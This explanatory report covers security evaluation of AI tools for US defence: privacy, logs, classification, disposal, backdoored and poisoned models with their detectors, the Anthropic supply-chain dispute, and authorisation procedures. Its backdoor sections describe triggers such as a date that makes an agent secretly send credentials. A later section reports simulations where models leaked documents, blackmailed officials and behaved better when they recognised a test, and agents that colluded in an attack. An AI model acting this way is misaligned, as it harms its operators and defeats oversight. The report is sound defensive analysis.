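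Differential privacy limits how sure an attacker can become, through membership inference, that a particular report was in the training data. If the attacker starts out 50% sure and δ is zero, studying the model can raise that to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is about 52% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and 99.97% when it is 8. A supplier's claim to use differential privacy therefore means little unless the supplier also gives the value of ε.

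Differential privacy's guarantee applies to individual records, but officials usually want to protect facts, which may appear in many records. If 40 reports mention the same secret, its effective ε can be 40 times as large. An ε of 0.1 would then become 4, and an attacker could be up to 98% sure that those reports were in the training data. Differential privacy is also designed to let a model learn what many records have in common. If hundreds of patrol reports show submarines turning back at the same point, the model may learn where that point is, and that could be the most valuable secret in the collection. The added noise also makes the model less accurate, especially when there are few training documents.

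### Logs and the people who can read them

According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot for unclassified work, logged and audited all interactions. It encrypted users' workspaces and kept uploaded documents private unless the user shared them. But users had to accept that the government could inspect or seize stored data at any time, so the encryption protected their files from outsiders and other users but not from authorised officials.

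A large log can be more sensitive than any single conversation in it. Fifty questions from one headquarters about docks, fuel and hospitals near the same strait could reveal a planned operation, even if each question is routine. The Air Force warned its users about this risk, called compilation, in the material they entered, and it also applies to the logs.

Deleting conversations after a month would reduce what a thief could steal, but could also destroy evidence of the theft. Teixeira's searches took place over two calendar years, and investigators with only a month of records would have missed most of a similar pattern. A sensible compromise is to delete the text of conversations early and keep a smaller record of who asked, when, and which version of each document the tool used. Investigators could then look up the documents in the original store. They would lose the exact wording of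 the questions and answers, so the tool might keep the full text of conversations flagged by an alert for longer.

Encryption protects logs and indexes on a stolen disk as long as the thief doesn't have the key. It protects them less while the system is running. The software normally has to decrypt embeddings to search them, so an attacker who controls the server, or an administrator with the right permissions, can read what the software reads.

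Suppliers are harder to check because some of their access depends on contracts that the public can't fully see. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Agreements from July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI allowed the companies to receive briefings on missions and threats, and test datasets for defence uses. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provided for the company's engineers to work inside military commands. Test datasets can reveal what analysts are working on if the questions are based on real tasks. Engineers who investigate faults may also need to see the conversations in which the faults occurred. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders can't tell whether it limits what the engineers may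 see.

A contract should state whether the supplier may train on users' conversations, what telemetry it collects, who can read that telemetry and when the supplier must delete it, including from backups. Because a contract can't guarantee that the supplier complies, assessors should also put canaries (unique marker strings) in test conversations, trigger some faults and examine everything the tool tries to send out. Fault reports matter even on an isolated network, because an engineer may ask to take one away.

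### What classification should a fine-tuned model carry?

Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, a fine-tuned model takes the combined label of its training documents. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion for companies, and adds that developers who want a model for a particular group should train it only on documents that everyone in the group may read. A headquarters with allied officers, for example, couldn't train a model for its whole staff on NOFORN reports.

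Until a classification official decides otherwise, the safer choice is to give the model the highest label among its training documents, even if only one of 10,000 was top secret. The model may have retained nothing from that document, but failed extraction attempts wouldn't prove that. The DoD guide has no specific rule for classifying weights and leaves differences between classification levels to other policies.

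In some cases, a model may need a higher classification than any of its training documents. Army researchers trained a model called TRACLM only on unclassified material that the government had already made public. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) says the model is very unlikely to produce classified content from its training data, but warns about classification by compilation. The researchers had not measured that risk and asked others to help quantify it. Officials should therefore review what a model can infer as well as the labels on its training documents.

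A high label also adds routine work, because someone must review even an unclassified letter drafted by a top secret model before it can move to an unclassified network. *SecureLLM* (2024) proposes avoiding some of this work by fine-tuning separately on each restricted collection and storing each set of changes as a small add-on. When a user signs in, the software combines only the add-ons for collections that the user may read. A user without special access would get the ordinary model, and staff could remove a whole collection by deleting its add-on. As with separate indexes, answers that draw on several collections would still need a combined label.

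### Disposal

The Pentagon has recently had to think about disposal because it spent much of 2026 replacing Anthropic's models on its classified systems. It will probably need to replace models often. According to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading supplier changes so quickly.

The DoD guide requires disposal plans to cover the model's data and weights, its test results, the software packages that run it and any web applications. It refers staff to the National Security Agency's manual for wiping or destroying storage devices. Test results are easy to overlook, but a red team's report may list attacks that still work on the model's replacement and secrets the team extracted. If assessors keep that report for comparison, it needs its own label and a secure archive.

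In the cloud, staff destroy stored data by destroying its encryption keys, since they can't shred the provider's disks. This can make every backup unreadable at once, but only if all the copies were encrypted and nobody kept a spare key. It also makes everything else the key protects unreadable, so an organisation can remove one compartment and keep the others only if it gave that compartment its own key from the start.

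Removing one document from a fine-tuned model is harder, because the document has no separate file or key to delete. If someone discovers that the training data included a top secret report by mistake, the safe response is to destroy that version of the model and retrain from one that predates the report's inclusion. Developers therefore need to keep earlier versions and a list of every document they used.

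Assessors can rehearse removing sensitive information from the tool before they need to. They could add a harmless invented report, ask the tool a few questions about it, and then ask staff to remove it as if someone had uploaded a secret file by mistake. They would then search the index, caches, conversation histories and logs, and ask the supplier for any telemetry from the test. They should also restore last week's backup on a separate machine, because restoring an old index may bring back a report that staff have deleted from the live system.

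## Can the model or its supplier be the source of compromise?

Someone who can interfere with a model during training, or on its way to the customer, can build harmful behaviour into its weights before the tool arrives. The company that sells the model may not know about it. The attacker then doesn't need to steal a log or plant a hostile document, which can influence a tool only if the tool reads it.

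### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from websites that almost anyone can add to. An attacker can *poison* this data by adding or changing text, often to create a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor didn't work with 100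 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models had learnt from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Gibberish is about the simplest backdoor output, and on a military network it would disrupt work but wouldn't leak anything. The experiment shows that developers can't count on a huge training collection to dilute the poison, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could make a much larger model steal files. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data for backdoors that switched a model from English to German or made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

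Fine-tuning may be a more practical target in a defence tool. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whose staff could include an attacker. But a team that fine-tunes on 5,000 reports can read them all, which nobody can do with text from the whole public web.

An attacker with access to a finished model can change some of its weights directly, without tampering with the training data. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies this risk in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Checking that a file came from the expected source wouldn't reveal such a change if the attacker made it before the source published the file.

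### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on a performance test, because its answers differ only when the trigger is present. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take almost 4,000 years. Coming close to the trigger doesn't help much either, because similar phrases rarely activated the backdoor in the German experiments.

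Statistics from ordinary red-team tests don't measure the risk from a backdoor, because they apply only to attempts like those in the test. An attacker who knows the backdoor's trigger will use it every time, and it may work every time.

The trigger may also be something testers don't think of as an input. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent with a backdoor triggered by the computer's date. When the date is in 2026, the agent sends login credentials to an outsider but gives the user the same answer as before, so the user sees nothing unusual. An evaluation in 2025 would have missed the backdoor. A filter that looks for hostile text would not catch this trigger, because the date is a normal part of the agent's input. Testers should therefore run the same tasks with different dates, user names and network settings, and compare every action the agent takes as well as its answers.

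Some backdoors work only part of the time. Such a backdoor may still be useful to an attacker if many people use the model or the trigger comes up often. If a backdoor activates one time in ten, a tester who tries the right trigger ten times still has a 35% chance of never seeing it activate.

### What each detector assumes

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to find backdoors in finished models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches developed by the programme's research teams. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when testers have similar clean models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint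 to detect. *Trigger inversion* works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it needs much more computing power.

Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Methods from 2026 have since made some progress. Models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and a Microsoft scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack* uses this to extract pieces of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The backdoors in that test always produced the same output. When the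 scanner's developers tried it on six models with a backdoor that produced insecure code, which varies more, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters.

Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor of the kind the scanner finds best. The scanner misses about 12% of these, so a clean result would reduce the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 800. That is useful, but an attacker who knew about the scanner would choose a different kind of backdoor. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 21%.

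Another scanner, Neural Sentinel, correctly classified four of the five backdoored models in its development tests. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* therefore recommends using it to decide which models to investigate further, but not to declare a model clean.

A detector sometimes finds phrases related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a model that repeats a hateful phrase when its input begins with a special marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked several phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. Those phrases would still give an investigator a valuable clue, though a trigger made of random characters might not leave one.

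*Linear probes* check for a backdoor while it is operating by measuring the model's internal activity along one direction that separates normal behaviour from hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues scored probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.998 when the poisoned training data put the harmful response straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come later. They were built from examples that contained the trigger, which a defender wouldn't normally have. In other research, probes built without the trigger still scored above 0.99 on models with deliberately implanted backdoors.

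| Method | What it assumes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | A backdoor leaves a measurable trace in the weights | The trace is too faint in large models |
| Trigger inversion | A search can reach an input that sets off the behaviour | Language models accept too many possible inputs |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model has memorised some poisoned examples | Less reliable when the harmful output varies |
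| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Texts related to the trigger stand out | Someone must still find the exact trigger |
| Linear probes | Testers can read the model's internal activity | Detect a backdoor only when the trigger appears |

Even a correct detection doesn't prove sabotage, because models can learn harmful shortcuts by accident. TrojAI researchers found that attackers may be able to exploit these "natural" trojans much like planted ones. Defenders also can't be sure of removing a backdoor once they find it. In an earlier experiment, ordinary safety training failed to remove backdoors triggered by the year. Some specialised training methods do better, but for a tool with access to classified information, the safer response is to stop using the model.

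### Questions for the supplier

Because no scan can rule out compromise in a large model, assessors also need evidence about who made it and who could have changed it. They should first ask where the weights came from. A company may fine-tune a model it downloaded and sell the result under its own name, in which case the customer needs to know about both versions. The supplier should also be able to list the main sources of the training data, explain how it filtered them and name any contractors who wrote or labelled examples.

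The model's weights are run by other software, and a malicious component in that software could copy every question even if the model has no fault. The supplier should therefore provide a list of components with their versions, including the code that loads the model and connects it to other tools. Files in some model formats can also run code as soon as someone opens them, so staff should open new files first on an isolated machine.

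Assessors need to know which of the supplier's employees can change the training data or the weights, whether a second person must approve each change, and whether the supplier would notice an unauthorised one. They should also ask who can change the model after delivery. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can replace it quickly, whereas it may have no way to change a copy on a government-controlled server. Assessors can check the supplier's access by examining the accounts and network connections that allow changes, then asking the supplier to attempt an unauthorised update during a test.

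Foreign ownership or control can rule out an AI tool before any technical test. Section 1532 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or AI subject to foreign influence or control. The ban covers the Chinese company DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, and extends to contractors, according to *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* by WilmerHale, a law firm that represents Anthropic. The defence secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for research, training, evaluation and some national security work, such as counterterrorism. Section 1513 calls for security standards for the AI that the Pentagon buys.

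The ban reduces the risk that a foreign government will order a company to tamper with a model, but it applies even if no one has found anything wrong with the model. It also can't exclude every foreign influence, because someone in a banned country could poison a public website that an American company uses for training.

### The Anthropic designation

In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated an American company, Anthropic, as a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions on the military's use of Claude but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic refused the day before. On the 27th, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and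 Hegseth announced that he would designate it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The Pentagon gave its reasons in a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic's terms would give the company a veto over military operations, and that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He also warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and said that Anthropic had become increasingly hostile in the press. He cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding and told the Pentagon that it had no objection to that use.

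Anthropic defended its two restrictions by saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. It also said it couldn't see the Pentagon's questions to Claude and couldn't alter or shut down a model already on the department's systems. The government did not rebut this evidence in the California case. Its lawyers argued that the real danger was that Anthropic could deliberately poison a future version.

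Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under the first, section 3252, was unlawful. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no reasonable basis for suspecting Anthropic of planning to do so. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process.

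On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims. The decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority applied the word to any skilful control of a product, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought it referred to deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not to a contractor's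 open insistence on its terms.

Outside opinion is divided too. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that the appeals ruling could turn a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce contractors.

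On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) suggested on 20 November that the court would probably agree. For now, the exclusion under the broader law remains in force, and so does the California ruling against the other designation.

Neither court was deciding whether anyone had found a backdoor in Claude, so neither ruling is a technical finding about the model. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The appeals court was mainly concerned with availability, since a commander may not be able to rely on a tool if its supplier objects to the mission. Buyers can legitimately consider this, but they can't assess it by testing the weights. Assessors should record separately whether the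 law permits the purchase, whether the contract permits the intended use, and whether tests have found a fault in the model. An excluded company's model may have no fault, and the models that replaced Claude, including xAI's Grok, need the same technical checks.

### A new model needs new evidence

The two cases also raised a problem with updates. According to Anthropic's evidence in California, a deployed copy of Claude doesn't change on its own. To update it, the company must train a new model to replace the old one, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for operations. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have no remote "kill switch", but noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's remark that the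 department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Keeping the old model protects the department from a bad update, but leaves it with an ageing tool. Replacing the model means repeating any test whose result depended on the weights, including backdoor scans and tests of prompt injection and memorisation. Results for the network or the document filter may still hold if those parts haven't changed. Even fine-tuning a model or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware changes the weights, so a scan of the original doesn't cover the altered copy.

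To check that the model in use is the one that was tested, assessors can compute a *cryptographic hash* of the model's files, a short value that is almost certain to change if anyone alters them. They record the hash during the evaluation and compare it with that of the running model. A match shows that the files are identical, but not that they are safe. If the supplier keeps the weights on its own servers, the customer usually can't compute the hash. The contract should then require notice before any change, and testers can repeat a fixed set of questions to look for unannounced changes. This check may miss small changes because a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

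### A model that acts against its operator

A model may act in ways that neither its developers nor its users want, even without an attacker or a dishonest supplier. Judge Lin's order describes this as a recognised risk of language models, and a greater one when they act with little supervision. For a security assessor, such an agent resembles an employee with an account and legitimate access to secrets.

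In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of simulations in which 16 models from several developers worked as email agents at fictional companies. In some scenarios the company planned to replace the model, and in others the company's aims conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model. Some models from every developer leaked confidential documents to a competitor or blackmailed an official in at least some runs. Instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

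The main objection is that the set-up was artificial. The researchers put the damaging information directly in front of the models and left them few other ways to achieve their goals. In a real office, a model would have far more irrelevant email to read and many more options. A model may also have treated the story as fiction. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged these limits and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The results therefore show that the models could act like this under pressure, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

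The difference between 55.1% and 6.5% is a problem for testers as well as critics, because if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a reassuring result may not apply to real operations. More recent evidence, which doesn't depend on a fictional office, came in August 2026, when the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and joined an attack on an outside company.

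A defence evaluation can look for such behaviour without determining why it happens. Testers could give an agent several weeks of realistic work on a copy of the system, with canaries in files the task doesn't require and a few chances to send them elsewhere. They should include both ordinary days and days when the agent's instructions conflict, and compare the agent's report of what it did with logs it can't edit. If a second model monitors the agent, it should preferably come from a different developer, because two copies of the same model could share a backdoor or fail in the same way.

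## How does a defence authority decide whether to allow a tool?

Testers report what they find, but someone else decides whether an AI tool goes into service. In the US military that person is the authorising official, who accepts or refuses the *residual risk*, the risk left after safeguards are in place. The decision comes near the end of the Risk Management Framework (RMF), a seven-step procedure for all military computer systems.

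The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) requires the head of each military department or defence agency to appoint an authorising official for every system. These officials must be government personnel, so the contractor that built a tool can't approve it. They must also complete training and have expertise in the technology involved. The expertise requirement is important for AI because someone who has spent years approving networks may know little about prompt injection.

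### The seven steps

The table shows how the framework would apply to the logistics tool.

| Step | What happens | Who produces the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | List the information the tool will handle and draw its system boundary | System owner and data owners |
| Categorise | Rate the harm that a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do | System owner and data owners |
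| Select | Choose safeguards and record them in a security plan | System owner and cybersecurity engineers |
| Implement | Build and configure the safeguards | Developers and administrators |
| Assess | Check whether the safeguards work | Security control assessor |
| Authorise | Accept or refuse the residual risk | Authorising official |
| Monitor | Watch for attacks, faults and changes | Cybersecurity team and system owner |

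The *system boundary* is the line around the components that one authorisation covers. If the logistics tool's document index is inside the boundary and the email server is outside, the DoD tailoring guide calls for a written agreement that describes how the two interact. The agreement is partly meant to stop network defenders from mistaking the tool's activity for an attack. The guide also urges teams to trace the life cycle of the information early. For an AI tool, that should include the embeddings, caches and logs, which a team used to ordinary databases could easily forget.

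When the owners categorise the tool, they rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately as low, moderate or high. The logistics tool might rate high for confidentiality because a leak could reveal that a frigate is damaged, and high for integrity because a false water depth could sink a ship. It might rate moderate for availability if staff keep their own port files. These ratings determine a starting set of safeguards, or *controls*, from a catalogue of more than a thousand published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For example, one control requires the system to enforce access permissions, and another requires it to filter output.

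The team then adjusts the set of controls to suit the tool and records any changes in the security plan. It may also count controls that another organisation already provides, such as the locks and guards at a data centre. This *inheritance* saves work, but the data centre's operator can't supply a rule about which planner may read the frigate's damage report.

The security control assessor examines the finished system and reports which controls work. Testers must send their cybersecurity results to the authorising official, and the National Security Agency (NSA) provides reports on threats. The team records any weaknesses it hasn't fixed in a *plan of action and milestones*, a list of repairs with dates. If scans find a serious flaw that the team can't fix before deployment, the official must either refuse the system or justify the risk in that plan.

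After approval, the cybersecurity team must review the controls at least once a year, scan for known flaws and install updates.

### One approval, two kinds of evidence

The July 2025 tailoring guide adapts this procedure to AI by dividing a tool into a model and the *infrastructure layer* that hosts it. The infrastructure layer, which provides computing power, storage and security monitoring, goes through the full framework and needs an authorisation to operate (ATO).

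The model goes through a shorter process called *Assess Only*, in which a team examines a component without giving it a separate authorisation to operate (ATO). The evidence should cover where the model came from, how its developers trained it, the results of scans and security tests, and how the team controls changes. It also includes a list of software components where applicable. This evidence becomes part of the infrastructure's package, which a security control assessor reviews before it goes to the authorising official.

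If a tool runs in a commercial cloud, part of it may already have been approved twice before the official reviews it. The cloud service can first get approval from FedRAMP, the civilian government's programme for checking cloud providers, which the Pentagon accepts for Impact Level 2. The Defense Information Systems Agency can then issue a provisional authorisation with extra military controls for more sensitive data. The organisation that wants the tool can use both approvals as evidence about the provider when it issues its own authorisation to operate (ATO).

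Adding a model to an approved system typically needs no new authorisation. The cybersecurity team must still check that the model won't create unacceptable risk, and the official makes the final decision. The guide says that a change in the system's overall risk should lead to a new authorisation.

Models change much faster than data centres, and this design lets a team replace a model without inspecting the building again. Teams can also reuse evidence about the same model for several tools. The authorising official still sees the model and its host in one package, which makes it harder for a project to present a good model without disclosing a poor host.

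But the risk often comes from the combination of components. The EchoLeak attack needed the email search, the model and the display of images to work together. One assessor could find that the servers met every requirement, and another that the model resisted most injected instructions, without either testing a hostile email in the finished tool. The guide calls for testing in realistic, contested conditions, which might reveal such a problem, but it leaves the test requirements to other documents. It also has no separate category for retrieval software or for the code that lets an agent act, although these largely determine what a manipulated model can reach.

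The guide's lists of recommended controls have a smaller problem. The list for developing AI includes *penetration testing*, in which specialists try to break in, and many controls for audit logs, but the lists for deployment and monitoring include neither. A system's standard controls will normally require logs anyway, and the guide describes its lists as a starting point. However, a hurried team could treat the deployment list as complete and never run a penetration test after real documents are added.

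Because the guide has no universal pass mark, each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. A tool that handles canteen menus should need less evidence than one that handles submarine positions. However, two officials could look at the same 300 failed attacks on the same tool and reach opposite decisions, and nothing in the guide would show which of them was wrong. An official could reduce this problem by writing down the acceptable leak rate before the tests, when there is less pressure to fit the standard to the result.

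Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a newer instruction on military software has, since 8 September, required each part of the department to define the risks and safeguards for every use of AI and to verify before deployment that performance and repairs are sufficient. Each organisation still decides what counts as sufficient.

The guide deliberately leaves out *zero trust*, an approach in which software checks every request for data, even one from inside the network. Its reason is that zero trust protects data whether or not AI is involved. That is fair for a document store that checks each user's own rights, but the guide doesn't help decide whose identity an agent should use.

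The guide also leaves differences between classification levels to other policies. It doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but organisations should use it in their annual reviews, so an older tool could run for months before anyone compared it with the new recommendations.

### Approval for testing, for use and for reuse

Defense Acquisition University's *Cybersecurity and Risk Management Framework* lists four decisions an authorising official can make: an interim authorisation to test, a full authorisation to operate (ATO), an ATO with conditions, and a denial. The first lets testers use a system in a realistic setting before anyone depends on it, which is particularly useful for an AI tool whose behaviour changes with the documents it uses and the systems it connects to.

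Under the tailoring guide, a system that has skipped steps or lacks adequate evidence should get no more than an ATO with conditions, and its gaps must go into the plan of action. Good conditions can reduce the harm while the team collects evidence. For the logistics tool, an official might allow 50 users for 90 days, block it from sending email and exclude the submarine compartment. A condition that only orders the team to finish its tests later leaves users exposed until then, and the official will find it harder to say no once thousands of people rely on the tool.

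A *continuous authorisation to operate (ATO)* replaces periodic renewal with constant evidence about the system. The Pentagon's 2022 policy requires continuous monitoring, the ability to respond to attacks as they happen, and an approved method of building and updating software. In July 2025 the department was still working out the criteria an AI system would have to meet, although the approach sounds well suited to AI.

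Under *reciprocity*, one official uses another's evidence instead of repeating the tests. According to the guide, the second official should check that the evidence fits the new use. Suppose the Navy approves the logistics tool for a headquarters with only American staff, and a joint headquarters with allied officers wants it too. The second official can probably reuse the model's backdoor scans and the checks on the servers. But the Navy had no reason to test whether the tool withholds NOFORN reports from allied officers, so the joint headquarters needs a new test. The second official couldn't tell that this test was missing from a summary of the Navy's result that said only "approved".

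### Paperwork and continuous monitoring

Critics say the framework rewards teams for completing documents. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that the framework became synonymous with bureaucracy and slow delivery. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, Shery Thomas, a Navy technology official, says staff often treated an ATO as an endpoint and needed to stop thinking in three-year approvals. If a supplier replaced its model every three months, a three-year approval would cover 12 models, but the evidence for that approval could describe only the first.

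The Pentagon largely agrees with the critics. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) blamed "static checklists" and manual processes for leaving systems vulnerable, and announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It has five phases:

- **Design:** engineers include security from the start.
- **Build:** they implement the design as the system reaches *initial operating capability*, when the first units can use it.
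- **Test:** testers validate the system and put it under stress before it reaches full operating capability.
- **Onboard:** the team switches on automated monitoring at deployment.
- **Operations:** dashboards and alerts show threats as they appear.

The phases come with ten principles, including automation, reciprocity, training and tests that imitate real threats. The construct seems to have changed the Department of War's aims before its rules. In July 2026, ten months after the announcement, the department's *Library* of public policies still listed the 2022 instruction and the AI tailoring guide.

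The order of the phases could be a problem for AI because, as the announcement describes them, a system can reach its first users during the build phase, before the most thorough tests. A fault in the logistics tool at that stage could let users read one another's restricted files, which is more serious than the faults that early users of an ordinary program may put up with. Officials could avoid this by giving early users only harmless documents until the red team has finished.

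Supporters of the construct argue that continuous monitoring makes up for the weaknesses of a single approval. Monitoring can detect things that no earlier test could, such as a newly published software flaw, an unannounced change of model or an employee who asks 400 questions about submarines in one night. Software can also check every passage the tool retrieves against the user's permissions, which is much better than checking a sample once a year.

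Some leaks are far harder to monitor because they look like ordinary answers. Suppose the logistics tool gives 10,000 answers a day and one of them paraphrases a restricted fact. If staff check 100 answers at random each day, each leak has a 1% chance of being in the sample. After 30 days and 30 leaks, there is a 74% chance (0.99^30) that staff have seen none of them, in which case a dashboard could show no incidents for the whole month.

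Monitoring can also detect a problem too late to prevent harm. Staff can often correct a false harbour survey before a ship sails if a monitor detects the error within an hour, but the reader of leaked information already has it by then.

Continuous monitoring therefore addresses the complaint that approvals go out of date, but not the complaint that paperwork replaces testing. To address the second complaint, the department has to keep attacking its own tools, especially after updates. Katie Arrington, who was performing the duties of Pentagon chief information officer when the department announced the construct, told GovCIO Media & Research that red teams were needed as well as monitoring. Congress has given that work some protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that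 section 1507 stops the defense secretary from eliminating certain red teams without first giving Congress a certification.

Section 1521 of the same act also requires mandatory timelines for officials' work on ATOs for cloud services. A deadline could keep a sound tool from waiting months for approval, but it could also push an official to decide before a difficult test has finished.

### What the 2026 defence act requires

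Congress passed the act in December 2025, and several of its sections deal with how the government evaluates AI.

| Section | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Department-wide policy on AI security | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practice and gaps | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Security framework for AI contractors | None; status update due 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Team to develop a standard assessment | 1 June 2026 |
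| 1533 | Lead organisations for different uses of AI | 1 January 2027 |
| 1533 | Finished assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assessment of all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |
| 6602 | List of AI systems that intelligence agencies could share | 18 December 2026 |
| 6603 | Testing standards for intelligence agencies | None |

Section 1512 could fill several gaps in the tailoring guide. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the policy must cover prompt injection, data leakage, model tampering and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The August report must assess the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software.

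The department does not appear to have published the policy. Its online library didn't list the policy in July, a month after the deadline, though officials may have issued it without publishing it. It is also unclear whether they delivered the August report or set up the assessment team on time. The act requires them to inform congressional committees but not the public, so they may have met both deadlines without announcing it.

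The assessment team has the broadest task. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) shows that the team's framework must include performance standards, test procedures and security requirements, which different offices now handle, and must let the department reuse other agencies' assessments. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) links Section 1533 to the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for an intelligence community standard on AI assurance.

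The act's definition of a "major" AI system excludes some highly sensitive tools because it requires a system to have at least 500 users a year, as well as meet tests of its importance and purpose. GenAI.mil easily passes the user threshold, but a tool that lets 40 analysts search the most sensitive intelligence on submarines does not, even though one leak from it could do more harm than thousands from a general chatbot. The smaller tool would still need an ordinary ATO, but the act wouldn't require the new assessment.

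Section 6603 makes the intelligence community's chief AI officer responsible for setting test standards in proportion to risk. It also calls for secure environments where agencies can test models before buying them. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* lists nine qualities to test, including performance, safety, fairness and trustworthiness, but not security. Its examples are translation, object detection and object recognition, not search or summaries. An agency could therefore write detailed standards for a translation model but none for whether a chatbot leaks documents, unless it read "safety" or "trustworthiness" broadly.

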